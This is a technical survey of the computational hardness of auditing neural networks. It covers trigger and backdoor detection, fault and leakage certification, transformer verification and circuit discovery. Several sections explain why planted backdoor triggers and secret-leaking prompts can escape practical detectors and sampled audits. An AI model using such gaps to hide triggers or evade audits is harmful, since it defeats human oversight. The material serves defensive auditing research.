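The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network that has a hazardous output exactly when some assignment of values makes the formula true. A particularly clean version appears in Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). Each variable u has one input, which can be any real number. Two pairs of ReLU units compute a value for u and a value for its negation:

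value of u = 2 ReLU(u − 1/2) − 2 ReLU(u − 1)

value of not-u = 2 ReLU(1/2 − u) − 2 ReLU(−u).

The first value is 0 up to u = 1/2, rises to 1 at u = 1 and stays there. The second is 1 up to u = 0, falls to 0 at u = 1/2 and stays there. For each clause, another pair of ReLU units takes the sum s of the values in the clause and limits it to at most 1:

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

The output unit adds up the clauses, so when all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses.

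Consider the formula (u or v) and (u or not-v) and (not-u or v), which is true only when u and v are both 1. Adding a fourth clause, (not-u or not-v), makes it impossible to satisfy. (Wurm's clauses have three parts, but repeating one part turns a clause of two into a clause of three.)

| u | v | Output with three clauses | Output with four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
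| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If an output counts as hazardous when it equals the number of clauses, then the first network produces a hazardous output on the input u = v = 1, and the second produces none on any input.

For the second network, the auditor only needs to check inputs of 0 and 1, even though the inputs can be any real numbers. Suppose the auditor rounds every input above 1/2 to 1 and every other input to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all its parts had the value 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing. Every other clause contributes at most 1. The output on any real input is therefore no higher than the output on the rounded input.

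Here that means four cases, but the number doubles with each added variable. For n variables and m clauses, the network has only 4n + 2m + 1 units besides its inputs, so a fast complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Wurm uses the same network to show that deciding several related claims is coNP-complete, including that two networks always give the same output and that a secret part of the input never affects the output. An auditor would have to prove the first claim to show that an edit to a network did not change its output.

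### Trigger detection

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a network and can switch on with a trigger. In image classifiers, the trigger is often a small patch of fixed pixel values. Wurm defines the query as follows. The auditor names the input positions I that the patch covers, a finite set G of values that each position can take, a set A of inputs and a target label. The question is whether

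there is a patch t ∈ G^I such that, for every x ∈ A, the network gives x with patch t the target label.

This definition is stricter than the usual idea of a backdoor because a patch that works on 99% of inputs does not count, so a "no" answer does not rule out a very effective trigger. It is also looser because the network does not have to behave normally without the patch. A network that gives every image the target label therefore counts as having a trigger.

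The query is in Sigma-2-p because checking a proposed patch is an output verification problem. To show that the query is complete for that class, Wurm reduces from the problem of deciding whether a formula with two groups of variables has a setting of the first group that makes it false for every setting of the second. The reduction builds the clause-counting network and adds a second output fixed at m − 1/2, where m is the number of clauses. The network gives the target label when this constant exceeds the count, which means that at least one clause is false. The patch covers the inputs for the first group of variables, and its values must be 0 or 1.

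For example, take the formula (u or v) and (u or not-v), with the patch covering u. The constant output is 1.5. If the patch sets u to 0, the count is the value of v plus the value of not-v, which is at most 1 for every real v, so the network always gives the target label and 0 is a trigger. If the patch sets u to 1, both clauses are true and the count is 2, so 1 is not a trigger. In general, a patch of zeros and ones is a trigger exactly when no setting of the remaining variables makes the formula true.

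An auditor therefore cannot, in general, detect triggers with polynomially many robustness checks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Each check is a coNP question. If polynomially many were enough, even with each check depending on earlier answers, a polynomial-time algorithm with access to an NP solver could detect triggers. Since trigger detection is complete for Sigma-2-p, the hierarchy would then collapse to the class of problems that such an algorithm can solve.

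An auditor can still check every patch when there are few of them. A patch of nine black-or-white pixels has 512 possible versions, but one of nine pixels with 256 grey levels has 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21. Practical detectors such as Neural Cleanse therefore search for promising patches without trying them all, so a trigger may exist even if the search finds none. Wurm's theorem is a worst-case result, separate from cryptographic methods for hiding particular backdoors from every efficient detector.

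Queries about removing a hazard have the same form. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, ask whether a modification of limited size can stop a model from leaking protected text on any prompt while preserving a list of harmless outputs. They prove that this problem is also Sigma-2-p-complete. Wurm studies a similar problem, whether changing at most k weights can make a network safe on every input, and shows that it is in the same class when the new weights come from a finite set. It is not known whether this problem is complete for the class.

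### Patches with real values

The proof for trigger detection does not work for patches that can take any real value. Consider (u or v) and (not-u or not-v), again with the patch covering u. Neither u = 0 nor u = 1 is a trigger, because the input v = 1 makes both clauses true in the first case and v = 0 does in the second. But if u = 1/2, both u and not-u have the value 0. The count is again the value of v plus the value of not-v, which is at most 1, so the network gives the target label for every v. So 1/2 is a trigger, but it matches no setting of the formula's variables. Wurm describes this as abstaining on a variable and gives an even simpler example, the clause (u or not-u).

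Trigger detection with real-valued patches is still in Sigma-2-p, but whether it is complete for that class is an open question, so it could be easier.

Real images fall between the two cases. With 256 grey levels from 0 to 1, no pixel is exactly 1/2, but 127/255 is close enough to act as a trigger in the example. Two extra ReLU units per patch pixel fix this by outputting 0 for every level up to 127/255 and 1 from 128/255 upwards. The proof then works for ordinary digital images. No such change works when pixels can take any real value, because a ReLU network is continuous and its output must pass through 1/2 between 0 and 1.

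Many detectors treat the patch as continuous so that they can search by gradient descent. Wurm suggests that this may explain why they often report "triggers" that match no planted backdoor, since the search can settle on values that no real patch could have. The example shows that this can happen in principle, but it is not evidence that this is the main cause in trained networks.

### Faults in the weights

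Radiation, attacks on memory and imprecise analogue chips can change a network's weights. An auditor may therefore give a range for each weight and ask whether there are weights within these ranges and an input in A that together give an output in B. The question is only whether such weights and such an input exist, so it might seem to belong in NP.

In ordinary output verification, each unit multiplies unknown activations by known weights, so the equations for a given list of active units are linear. But if the weights are also unknown, each unit multiplies two unknowns, and later layers multiply the results again. The auditor must then decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of problems that reduce to this question is called the existential theory of the reals, which contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable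 with a polynomial amount of memory.

A small network shows what can go wrong. Its input is fixed at 1, and two weights x and y, each between 1/2 and 2, produce units with the values x and y. A third weight, q, appears on two connections. One starts from the input and produces q, and the other starts from the unit with value x and produces qx. Suppose that an output is hazardous when

q = y, qx = 1 and x + x = y.

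The first two conditions give xy = 1. Together with the third they give 2x² = 1, so x = 1/√2. The fault exists, but no finite decimal or ratio of integers equals the faulty weight, so the usual argument for short evidence fails.

Wurm proves that the query is complete for the existential theory of the reals by reducing from systems in which every equation has the form x + y = z or xy = 1. The networks in the proof contain no ReLU units, so with fixed weights they are linear and can be verified in polynomial time. The query remains complete even when the permitted ranges shrink as the network grows, so more precise manufacturing does not remove the difficulty. For ReLU networks, deciding the opposite claim, that no fault within the ranges leads to a hazardous output, is complete for the corresponding class of "for all" statements.

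The theorem assumes that weights can take any real value within their ranges, which fits analogue hardware best. In digital memory each weight has finitely many possible values, so the faulty weights can be part of the evidence, and the query is in NP again. The proof also needs some weights to be shared by two connections, as they are in convolutional networks. The complexity is open if every weight appears only once, or if only one weight is faulty. Random noise on the weights is a different problem, because the theorem concerns worst-case values.

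### Fixed precision

Computers also round activations, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, examine whether rounding changes the complexity. If the network already uses a fixed number of bits, finding a violation is still NP-complete. The violating input now has a limited number of bits, so it is short evidence by itself. The problem remains hard because the networks that encode logical formulas need only simple weights, such as 0, 1/2 and 1.

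Some researchers had read an earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues as showing that rounding raises the complexity to PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues show that this happens only when the auditor starts with a full-precision network, specifies the number of bits separately, and defines the hazardous outputs by conditions on individual bits. A short query can then refer to inputs exponentially longer than itself, because even a bit count of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write. For the linear conditions that most verifiers use, verifying the rounded network directly stays in NP.

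### Networks that run repeatedly

Some systems apply the same network many times, feeding its output back in as the next input. An auditor may want to know whether such a system ever reaches a hazardous state. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that this is hard even when every layer has only four units. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

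- If the running time may grow with the number of steps itself, the problem is NP-complete. An auditor can treat 1,000 steps as one network made of 1,000 copies.
- If the running time may grow only with the number of digits in the limit, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP, also written NEXPTIME, resembles NP but allows exponentially long evidence and exponential time to check it.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

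The proof constructs a network that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network stores the tape in the digits of a number in base 4, using the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. Numbers whose first base-4 digit is 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so there is a gap that lets a continuous function separate them. Multiplying 55/64 by 4 and subtracting 3 leaves 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4. This removes the first digit and so moves the network one cell along the tape.

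The network keeps four such numbers. The first holds the part of the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and the second holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. The third is working space. The fourth becomes positive, and stays positive, if the network ever reads an invalid digit. The fourth number is necessary because an auditor normally asks about a whole region of inputs, and most points in the region do not represent a tape. The proof excludes those points by defining a hazardous state as one in which the machine has stopped and the fourth number is still zero.

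This construction depends on exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies any error by 4, and storing k cells takes 2k bits. If each of the four numbers has 16 bits, the system has at most 2^64 states and must eventually repeat one, so the problem becomes decidable. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to become easier if the network never increases the distance between two states, but they have not proved this. For a network that runs only once, finding a violation is NP-complete even when the network is four units wide, so making networks narrow does not make verification easy.

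### Transformers with unlimited input

Transformers process sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an attention layer, each position collects information from other positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The basic verification question is whether any sequence makes the transformer output 1. The answer depends on how the layer combines positions, how precisely it calculates and how long the sequence can be.

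Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that whether any input produces a given output is undecidable for transformers that attend only to the highest-scoring positions. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether square tiles can be arranged so that neighbouring tiles match, which is undecidable when the arrangement's size is unlimited. The input sequence lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer uses attention to compare each tile with its neighbours. The proof needs the number of bits used to represent each number to grow with the length of the sequence, but only logarithmically.

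Current language models use softmax attention instead, which gives every position some weight. The 2024 paper left this case open. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that two softmax attention layers are enough for undecidability, even if the transformer has no information about the order of the tokens. Attention can calculate the share of tokens of each type by averaging over the sequence. The proof uses these shares to test whether the numbers of tokens solve a polynomial equation. For example, three tokens of one type and two of another would represent the solution x = 3, y = 2 to the equation x² = 2y² + 1. The transformer outputs 1 only on solutions, so an input that makes it output 1 exists exactly when the equation can be solved in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every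 polynomial equation. This result also requires sequences of unlimited length and precision that grows with the length.

With fixed precision the question becomes decidable, but it can still be extremely hard. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that it is EXPSPACE-complete for unique-hard-attention transformers, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. In these transformers, each position copies information from the single position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost candidate. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem, and this does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, because EXPSPACE is known to contain problems that are not in P.

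Their proof also uses tiles. The sequence labels each tile with its column number, written with N binary digits, so there can be 2^N columns. The transformer attends to the previous label to check that the numbers go up by one, and to the most recent tile with the same column number to check that each tile matches the one in the previous row. Since the number of rows is unlimited, the rows can record the successive steps of a computer with 2^N memory cells. One such computer counts from zero to the largest number it can store. As a result, there are transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest input with output 1 has at least 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308.

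The table compares the results.

| Attention and position information | Precision | Sequence length | Is there an input with output 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only, detailed positions | Grows with length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax, no positions | Grows with length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| One highest score, only earlier or only later tokens visible | Fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
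| Softmax or highest scores, repeating pattern of positions | Fixed | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Highest scores only, detailed positions | Any | Limited, counted in digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Highest scores only, detailed positions | Any | Limited, counted in tokens | NP-complete |

The third and fourth rows are consistent because they cover different kinds of transformers. In the third, a position can attend only to earlier tokens or only to later ones, which lets the transformer find the most recent matching tile. The transformers in the fourth row have no such restriction. Language models do restrict attention to earlier tokens, but their maximum context length rules out the enormous inputs in the EXPSPACE proof.

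### Language models with limited prompts

The last row of the table is the closest to a deployed language model, which has fixed precision and a limited context. In Feng and Stiller's analysis of this case, the auditor specifies a set of permitted prompts, a rule for generating text and an efficient test for whether an output leaks protected information. If the model generates text without randomness, finding a leaking prompt is NP-complete and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. The problem is therefore no longer undecidable, but certification is still as hard as output verification for ReLU networks.

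Feng and Stiller prove that certification is this hard even for transformers with two attention layers and one attention head (a single attention calculation) in each. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether guests can be divided between two rooms so that at least k quarrelling pairs are separated. The free tokens of the prompt assign guests to rooms, the first layer computes summaries for each pair, and the second adds them up. The proof does not depend on tiny numerical differences between outputs, but its transformers lack the feed-forward layers of real models.

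If there is only one attention layer with one head, certification takes polynomial time. The model's choice between two outputs then depends on the sign of

β + A/B,

where β is a constant, and A and B each add up one contribution from every token. Since B is positive, the sign is the same as that of βB + A. This is also a sum with one term per token, so the auditor can find its largest possible value one position at a time. The method still works if earlier layers look only at short windows of neighbouring tokens. With two heads, the expression becomes β + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂. Clearing the fractions now multiplies contributions from different tokens, and exact certification is coNP-complete.

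Randomness makes certification harder. Chatbots usually choose each token at random, so an auditor might claim that no prompt has more than a 1% chance of causing a leak. Checking this exactly for even one prompt can require counting the random choices that lead to a leak. For any fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, certification is complete for coNP^PP, the class of coNP-type problems in which checking a single case can involve such a count. If the only random choice is a final draw from a table of probabilities that the model has already computed, the problem is in coNP again.

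An auditor who can only check whether each prompt leaks a secret must try every permitted prompt before certifying that none does. Feng and Stiller measured how often an auditor who stops earlier would miss a leak. They trained two Qwen3 models to memorise fictitious 16-character secrets, and then to refuse requests for them. For each of 48 combinations of a secret and a version of a model, they ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. At least one prompt leaked the secret in 30 of the 48 cases. An auditor who tried 256 random prompts per case would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of those 30 cases. Where only one prompt leaked the secret, the auditor would have needed 3,892 random prompts for a 95% chance of finding it.

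The result also depended on how the models ran. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, the number of leaking cases rose from 30 to 31. In the additional case, one prompt leaked, and only in the grouped run. A certificate for one way of running a model may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same weights and prompts. Feng and Stiller could check every prompt only because the set was small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens.

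## Audits that stay feasible

Some hard audit queries become feasible when a particular quantity, such as the number of suspect neurons, is small. Suppose an auditor thinks that five neurons in a network of 10,000 produce a harmful output. There are about 8 × 10^17 sets of five neurons, so a machine that tests a million sets per second would need about 26,000 years to try them all. If the auditor instead has a list of 20 suspect neurons, the same machine can test all of the list's roughly one million subsets in about a second.

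Searching every set of k neurons in a network of n neurons takes about n^k tests, so the search becomes slower as the network grows, even if k stays the same. Searching every subset of a list of k suspect neurons takes 2^k tests, regardless of the network's size. Only the second search is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). Before relying on a parameter being small, an auditor needs to know whether an FPT method exists for that parameter and whether it is small in the networks that need auditing.

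### Small circuits in large networks

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard even when the most obvious quantities are small. They reduce the problem of finding k mutual friends to this one. The reduction always builds a perceptron with four layers, one input, one output and no weight larger than 1, and the largest bias and permitted circuit size depend only on k. For 1,000 people with 20,000 friendships and k = 10, the perceptron has 21,002 units, and the auditor must find a sufficient circuit of at most 57 units. A fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) method for finding small circuits in shallow networks would therefore also give an FPT method for finding k mutual friends, which is W[1]-hard.

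Under standard assumptions, the query is not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) even when all the quantities in the table are small at once. This holds for both local and global queries.

| Query | Quantities that can all be small | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, circuit size | W[1]-hard |
| Ablation | Depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, number of units removed | W[1]-hard |
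| Clamping | Depth, outputs, weights, biases, number of units clamped | W[1]-hard |
| Patching | Depth, outputs, weights, biases, number of units patched | W[2]-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Depth, inputs, outputs, weights, circuit size | W[1]-hard |
| Robustness | Depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, number of units removed | coW[1]-hard |

W[2] is the next class above W[1] in the W-hierarchy, and complexity theorists believe that each class in this series contains harder problems than the one before. The class coW[1] contains the W[1] problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

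Bounding depth and width together makes these queries fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), but only because it bounds the total number of units. A network with at most 4 layers of 5 units has at most 20 units, so an auditor can try all 2^20 subsets. For a network of 126 layers with 50,000 units each, the auditor would have to try 2^6,300,000 subsets. The theorems do not cover networks that are narrow but very deep.

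### Searching within a suspect set

The robustness query is to determine whether removing up to k units from a set H of suspects can change the network's output on a given input. It is easier when the auditor can keep H small. Adolfi and colleagues' algorithm removes each subset of H with at most k units in turn and runs the network, which takes at most 2^|H| runs. At a tenth of a second per run, testing every subset takes about 29 hours for 20 suspects, 3.4 years for 30 and 3,500 years for 40. Limiting k also reduces the number of runs. With k = 3, for example, 50 suspects have only 20,875 non-empty subsets to test.

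The auditor can also use the same runs to answer the ablation query within H, because any subset that changes the output is an ablation set. Recording every result lets the auditor find the smallest ablation set that contains only suspected units. The answer does not cover units outside H, so a mechanism the auditor did not suspect could still produce the behaviour.

The paper's main text describes robustness as FPT in |H| for both local and global queries, but its table of results leaves the global case open. The appendix proves the global result only when the number of inputs is also small, because the algorithm tries every combination of input values for every subset of suspects. With 20 suspects and 10 binary inputs, it needs up to 2^30 runs.

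A small suspect set H does not make the global query feasible. Consider a network that counts the true clauses of a formula with m clauses, like the one in Wurm's proof, with an added unit s that always has the value 1. The network outputs 1 when the count plus s is at least m + 1. It therefore outputs 1 on exactly the binary inputs that make every clause true, but if s is removed, it outputs 0 on every input. So removing s changes some output exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Deciding whether it does is as hard as 3-SAT even though H contains only one unit, so no method is FPT in |H| alone unless P = NP.

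An auditor could still replace each run with a call to a verifier that compares the damaged network with the original on every input. With five suspects and k = 2, this takes only 15 calls. Each call is a coNP question, but a small H keeps the number of calls low.

### Networks with few inputs

Output verification also becomes easier when the network has very few inputs. A hidden ReLU unit is active on one side of a boundary and inactive on the other. With two inputs, each boundary in the first hidden layer is a straight line, and these lines divide the plane into regions. The same units are active throughout each region, so linear programming can check each one in polynomial time.

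With one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. For 100 units, this gives 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this method to prove that verification takes polynomial time in the number of units when d is fixed.

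They prove the same for two-level lattice networks, which output the maximum of several minimums of linear functions. These networks can represent any function that a ReLU network can, but some deep networks would need exponentially more units in this form, so converting them can make them too large to verify.

Few inputs may be realistic if the auditor narrows the question. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, but an auditor might only want to know whether changes in brightness and contrast can make one photograph trigger a harmful output. Every such image has the form

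a × photograph + b,

where a sets the contrast and b the brightness. The network then has two inputs, a and b. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units, there are at most 500,501 regions to check. With a second hidden layer of the same width, each region can split into as many again, and the limit rises to about 2.5 × 10^11. The resulting proof covers changes in brightness and contrast, but no other changes to the photograph.

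Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, generalise the method to any number of hidden layers. With h hidden layers of at most n units, it takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no FPT method exists for d, even with one hidden layer. They consider whether any input makes a single output positive, a basic form of output verification.

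Earlier hardness proofs use a separate input for each variable of a formula, so they do not apply to networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues instead reduce from a version of CLIQUE, also W[1]-hard, in which guests sit at k tables and the task is to choose one guest from each table so that all k are friends with each other. They encode each choice of guest as a single number.

For example, let Ann and Ben sit at the first table, Cara and Dan at the second, and Eve at the third. Their numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, which have the useful property that every pair has a different sum. The network has one input per table, and the input chooses a guest by taking that guest's number. Its output adds up two kinds of narrow bump, each with height 1:

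- a guest bump for each guest, centred where the input for the guest's table equals the guest's number
- a friendship bump for each pair of friends at different tables, centred where the inputs for their tables add up to the sum of their numbers.

Each bump needs three ReLU units. A guest bump at the number a, for example, is

8 ReLU(x − a + 1/8) − 16 ReLU(x − a) + 8 ReLU(x − a − 1/8).

If Ann, Cara and Eve are all friends, the inputs 1, 4 and 13 give three guest bumps and three friendship bumps, for a total of 6. If Ann and Eve are not friends, and no other three guests are all friends, the total never exceeds 5. To exceed 5, all six terms would have to be positive. Each input would then be within 1/8 of some guest's number, so the sum of any two inputs would be within 1/4 of the sum of those two guests' numbers. It would also have to be within 1/4 of the sum for a pair of friends. Since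 different pairs have different whole-number sums, these must be the same pair, so the two guests must be friends.

Subtracting 5 makes the network's output positive exactly when the host can find three friends. Larger instances use more units but still only k inputs, so a method that is FPT in the number of inputs would find groups of k friends.

The problem gets even harder with depth. For networks with h hidden layers, the problem is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs, and with unlimited depth it is NP-hard even for a single input. Accepting an approximate answer does not make it easier in general, because estimating the network's maximum output to within any constant factor is also W[h]-hard.

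Froese and colleagues also conclude that checking regions one by one is close to the fastest possible method. That conclusion is less secure than the W-hardness results because it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which they do not require.

A few related questions are FPT in the number of input variables, d. One is whether a network with a single hidden layer always gives different outputs for different inputs, which an earlier algorithm by Froese and colleagues decides in time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial. The factor (d + 1)^d is 7,776 for d = 5 but about 3 × 10^26 for d = 20, so an FPT method can still be impractical for moderate values of d. With two or more hidden layers, the question is probably no longer FPT.

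A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If this constant is small, no input close to a safe one produces a very different output. Computing it is W[1]-hard for ordinary networks with one hidden layer. For networks whose output is a convex function of the input, which language models are not, the problem is FPT or even solvable in polynomial time, depending on how the auditor measures distance.

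### Parameter values in language models

Real language models have few layers, but even four-layer networks are hard to audit. Language models also have many units, and the number depends on what counts as a unit. In a transformer, the main choices are attention heads and neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). The table uses the developers' published dimensions for three models with downloadable weights.

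| Model | Unit | Number of units | Sets of five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019), 12 layers | Attention head | 144 | 4.8 × 10^8 |
| GPT-2 small | MLP neuron | 36,864 | 5.7 × 10^20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024), 126 layers | Attention head | 16,128 | 9.1 × 10^18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | MLP neuron | 6.7 million | 1.1 × 10^32 |
| Kimi K2 (2025), 61 layers | MLP neuron | 47 million | 2.0 × 10^36 |

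At 1,000 runs per second, an auditor could test every set of five attention heads in GPT-2 small in about six days. Testing every set of five neurons would take about 18 billion years. Searching over larger units is faster but gives a less precise answer. If a hazardous mechanism uses only part of an attention head, an audit of whole heads cannot separate it from the head's other functions.

Some researchers use learned features instead. They train a second network to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, hoping that each pattern has a single meaning. In 2024 Anthropic extracted dictionaries of up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so using features can increase the number of units. But on average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. For a local query, an auditor could start with the active features, although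 even 300 units have about 2 × 10^10 subsets of size five. The dictionary also reproduces the layer only approximately, so a circuit of features may leave out part of what the network does.

The number of inputs is too large for the region method. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token as 16,384 numbers, so even a one-token prompt has 16,384 inputs if the auditor lets these numbers vary freely. If the auditor treats tokens as discrete choices instead, the list of possible prompts is finite but grows exponentially with prompt length.

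The auditor chooses the size of the suspect set, so it need not grow with the network. Testing 20 suspects takes the same number of runs in a large network as in a small one, although each run takes more compute in the large one. The difficult part is choosing which 20 to test.

### Finding one breaking point

An auditor can also settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, which only has to contain one unit known to be indispensable. Adolfi and colleagues call that unit the breaking point and prove that an auditor can always find such a circuit for given inputs in polynomial time.

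The proof works by removing the network's units one at a time, in any order. The full network produces the behaviour and the empty one does not, so at some step removing a unit must turn a working circuit into one that fails. That working circuit is quasi-minimal, and the unit removed at that step is its breaking point.

The auditor does not need to test the whole chain. They can use bisection:

1. Test the circuit halfway between the last one known to work and the first one known to fail.
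2. If it works, continue with the later half of the chain. If it fails, continue with the earlier half.
3. Stop when a working circuit and a failing circuit are next to each other.

Each test halves the remaining part of the chain, so a network with a million units needs about 20 tests. The method works even if the behaviour disappears and returns several times along the chain, because the remaining part always starts with a circuit that works and ends with one that fails.

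The earlier network with a trigger t and hidden units g, h and r shows how much the result depends on the order. The network outputs 1 when g + h + r/2 − 1 ≥ 0, and all three hidden units equal 1 when t = 1.

| Units removed | Sum, order r, g, h | Output | Sum, order g, h, r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First two | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| All three | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

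In the first order, the auditor gets the smallest circuit, {t, h, output}. In the second, the auditor gets {t, h, r, output}, where r is unnecessary. The breaking point is h both times, but removing h from the whole network does not stop the harmful output, because g is still there. Removing a breaking point disables its circuit, but the network may have other circuits for the same behaviour.

The guarantee by itself is very weak. If the order starts with the output unit, the first removal already destroys the behaviour, and the method returns the whole network with the output unit as its breaking point. This answer is correct but useless to the auditor. Useful results depend on an order that removes unimportant units first. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights or gradients to choose the order, but no theorem guarantees that the resulting circuit will be small.

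In the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, the first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit, because together they give the right output and removing the first one makes it wrong. But the other four cancel in pairs, so the first would be enough alone.

Bisection also works for patching, with the chain reversed. The auditor records the activations on a harmless input, then patches more and more units into runs on harmful inputs. The harmful output remains when no units are patched, and the network gives the harmless output when all of them are. Bisection finds a set of units that works on all the given inputs but fails on at least one if a particular unit is left out. For a million units and 1,000 inputs, this takes about 20,000 runs. An auditor can therefore quickly find an intervention for known harmful prompts, but it may overwrite most of the network and destroy its useful abilities.

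For the global versions of these queries, bisection would still need only about 20 tests, but each test would have to compare two networks on every possible input.

### Why greedy pruning gives useful results

Many tools for finding circuits remove components one at a time. One of the best known is ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. Adolfi and colleagues say it removes a component only when this changes the network's behaviour slightly or not at all. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it cannot find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network unless P = NP.

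A greedy search can solve the quasi-minimal query. Whenever the search keeps a component, the current circuit works but would fail without that component, which makes the component a breaking point. A later removal may make that component unnecessary, so Hadad and colleagues prove only that a single greedy pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit, not that it ends with one.

The number of tests depends on how much the auditor wants to know. The table assumes that each test checks one candidate circuit.

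| Method | Guarantee | Tests for n units | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Ends with a quasi-minimal circuit | About log2(n) | 20 |
| One greedy pass | Visits a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 1 million |
| Repeated greedy passes | No single unit can be dropped | Up to about n^2 | Up to about 10^12 |

A greedy pass normally produces smaller circuits than bisection because it tries to remove every component. If adding units to a passing circuit never makes it fail the test, the greedy pass also guarantees a minimal circuit, meaning one that would fail if the auditor removed any group of units. Finding a minimal circuit of any size then takes n tests, whereas the complexity of this query is still open for plain sufficiency.

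Hadad and colleagues propose a stricter test that covers both a region of inputs and the activations of the missing units. They prove that it meets this condition if those activations come from at least the same region and the network can produce any combination of them. The second requirement is hard to meet because units that respond to the same feature usually change together.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between minimal and quasi-minimal circuits explains why pruning tools often return circuits with unnecessary parts, and why results vary across tasks and settings. The example with r fits this account, since changing the order gave circuits of different sizes for the same network and input. But the example does not show how much of the variation in practice comes from the order rather than from other choices, such as the threshold for a "slight" change.

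### Neurons that respond to a concept

The query for gnostic neurons is also tractable. The auditor supplies one set of inputs that contain a concept and one set that don't. The algorithm runs the network on each input, records the activations and keeps the neurons that reach a threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. With 1,000 inputs in each set, this takes 2,000 runs, even in a model with millions of neurons.

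The prompt sets must be large enough to rule out coincidences. Suppose each of the 6.7 million neurons in Llama 3.1 405B were above the threshold on half of all prompts, independently and at random. With ten prompts of each kind, a neuron would pass with probability 1/2^20, so about six neurons would pass by chance. With 50 of each kind, almost certainly none would.

A neuron that passes may still have no effect on the behaviour. In the example with g, h and r, all three hidden units are 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, so all three pass, yet r cannot produce the harmful output alone. Adolfi and colleagues note that an auditor can add a test of each unit's effect without making the query intractable. If that test removes units one at a time, it fails here because no single removal changes the output. The units that pass are more useful as a set of suspects. An auditor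 who tests all eight subsets of g, h and r will find that g and h must both be removed to stop the harmful output.

This approach needs examples of the concept. If a model behaves harmfully only after a trigger phrase, an auditor who doesn't know the phrase cannot collect those examples. A global version of the query would require a unit to separate two concepts on every possible input, and the complexity of that version is an open question.

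### Handing local queries to a SAT solver

The local queries for sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping and patching are in NP, so an auditor can translate them into SAT. Although SAT is NP-complete, solvers can often handle large formulas. Adolfi and colleagues recommend this translation as a way to use methods better understood than current interpretability tools, but they do not test it.

The translation gives each unit a variable that is true if the auditor keeps the unit. In the example with t = 1, call these variables G, H and R. The harmful output requires

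2G + 2H + R ≥ 2,

where true counts as 1 and false as 0. This is the same as "G or H". To look for a sufficient circuit with at most one hidden unit, the auditor adds the condition that at most one variable is true, and the solver might return G. If the auditor allows no hidden units, the solver reports that no solution exists. This proves that one hidden unit is the minimum.

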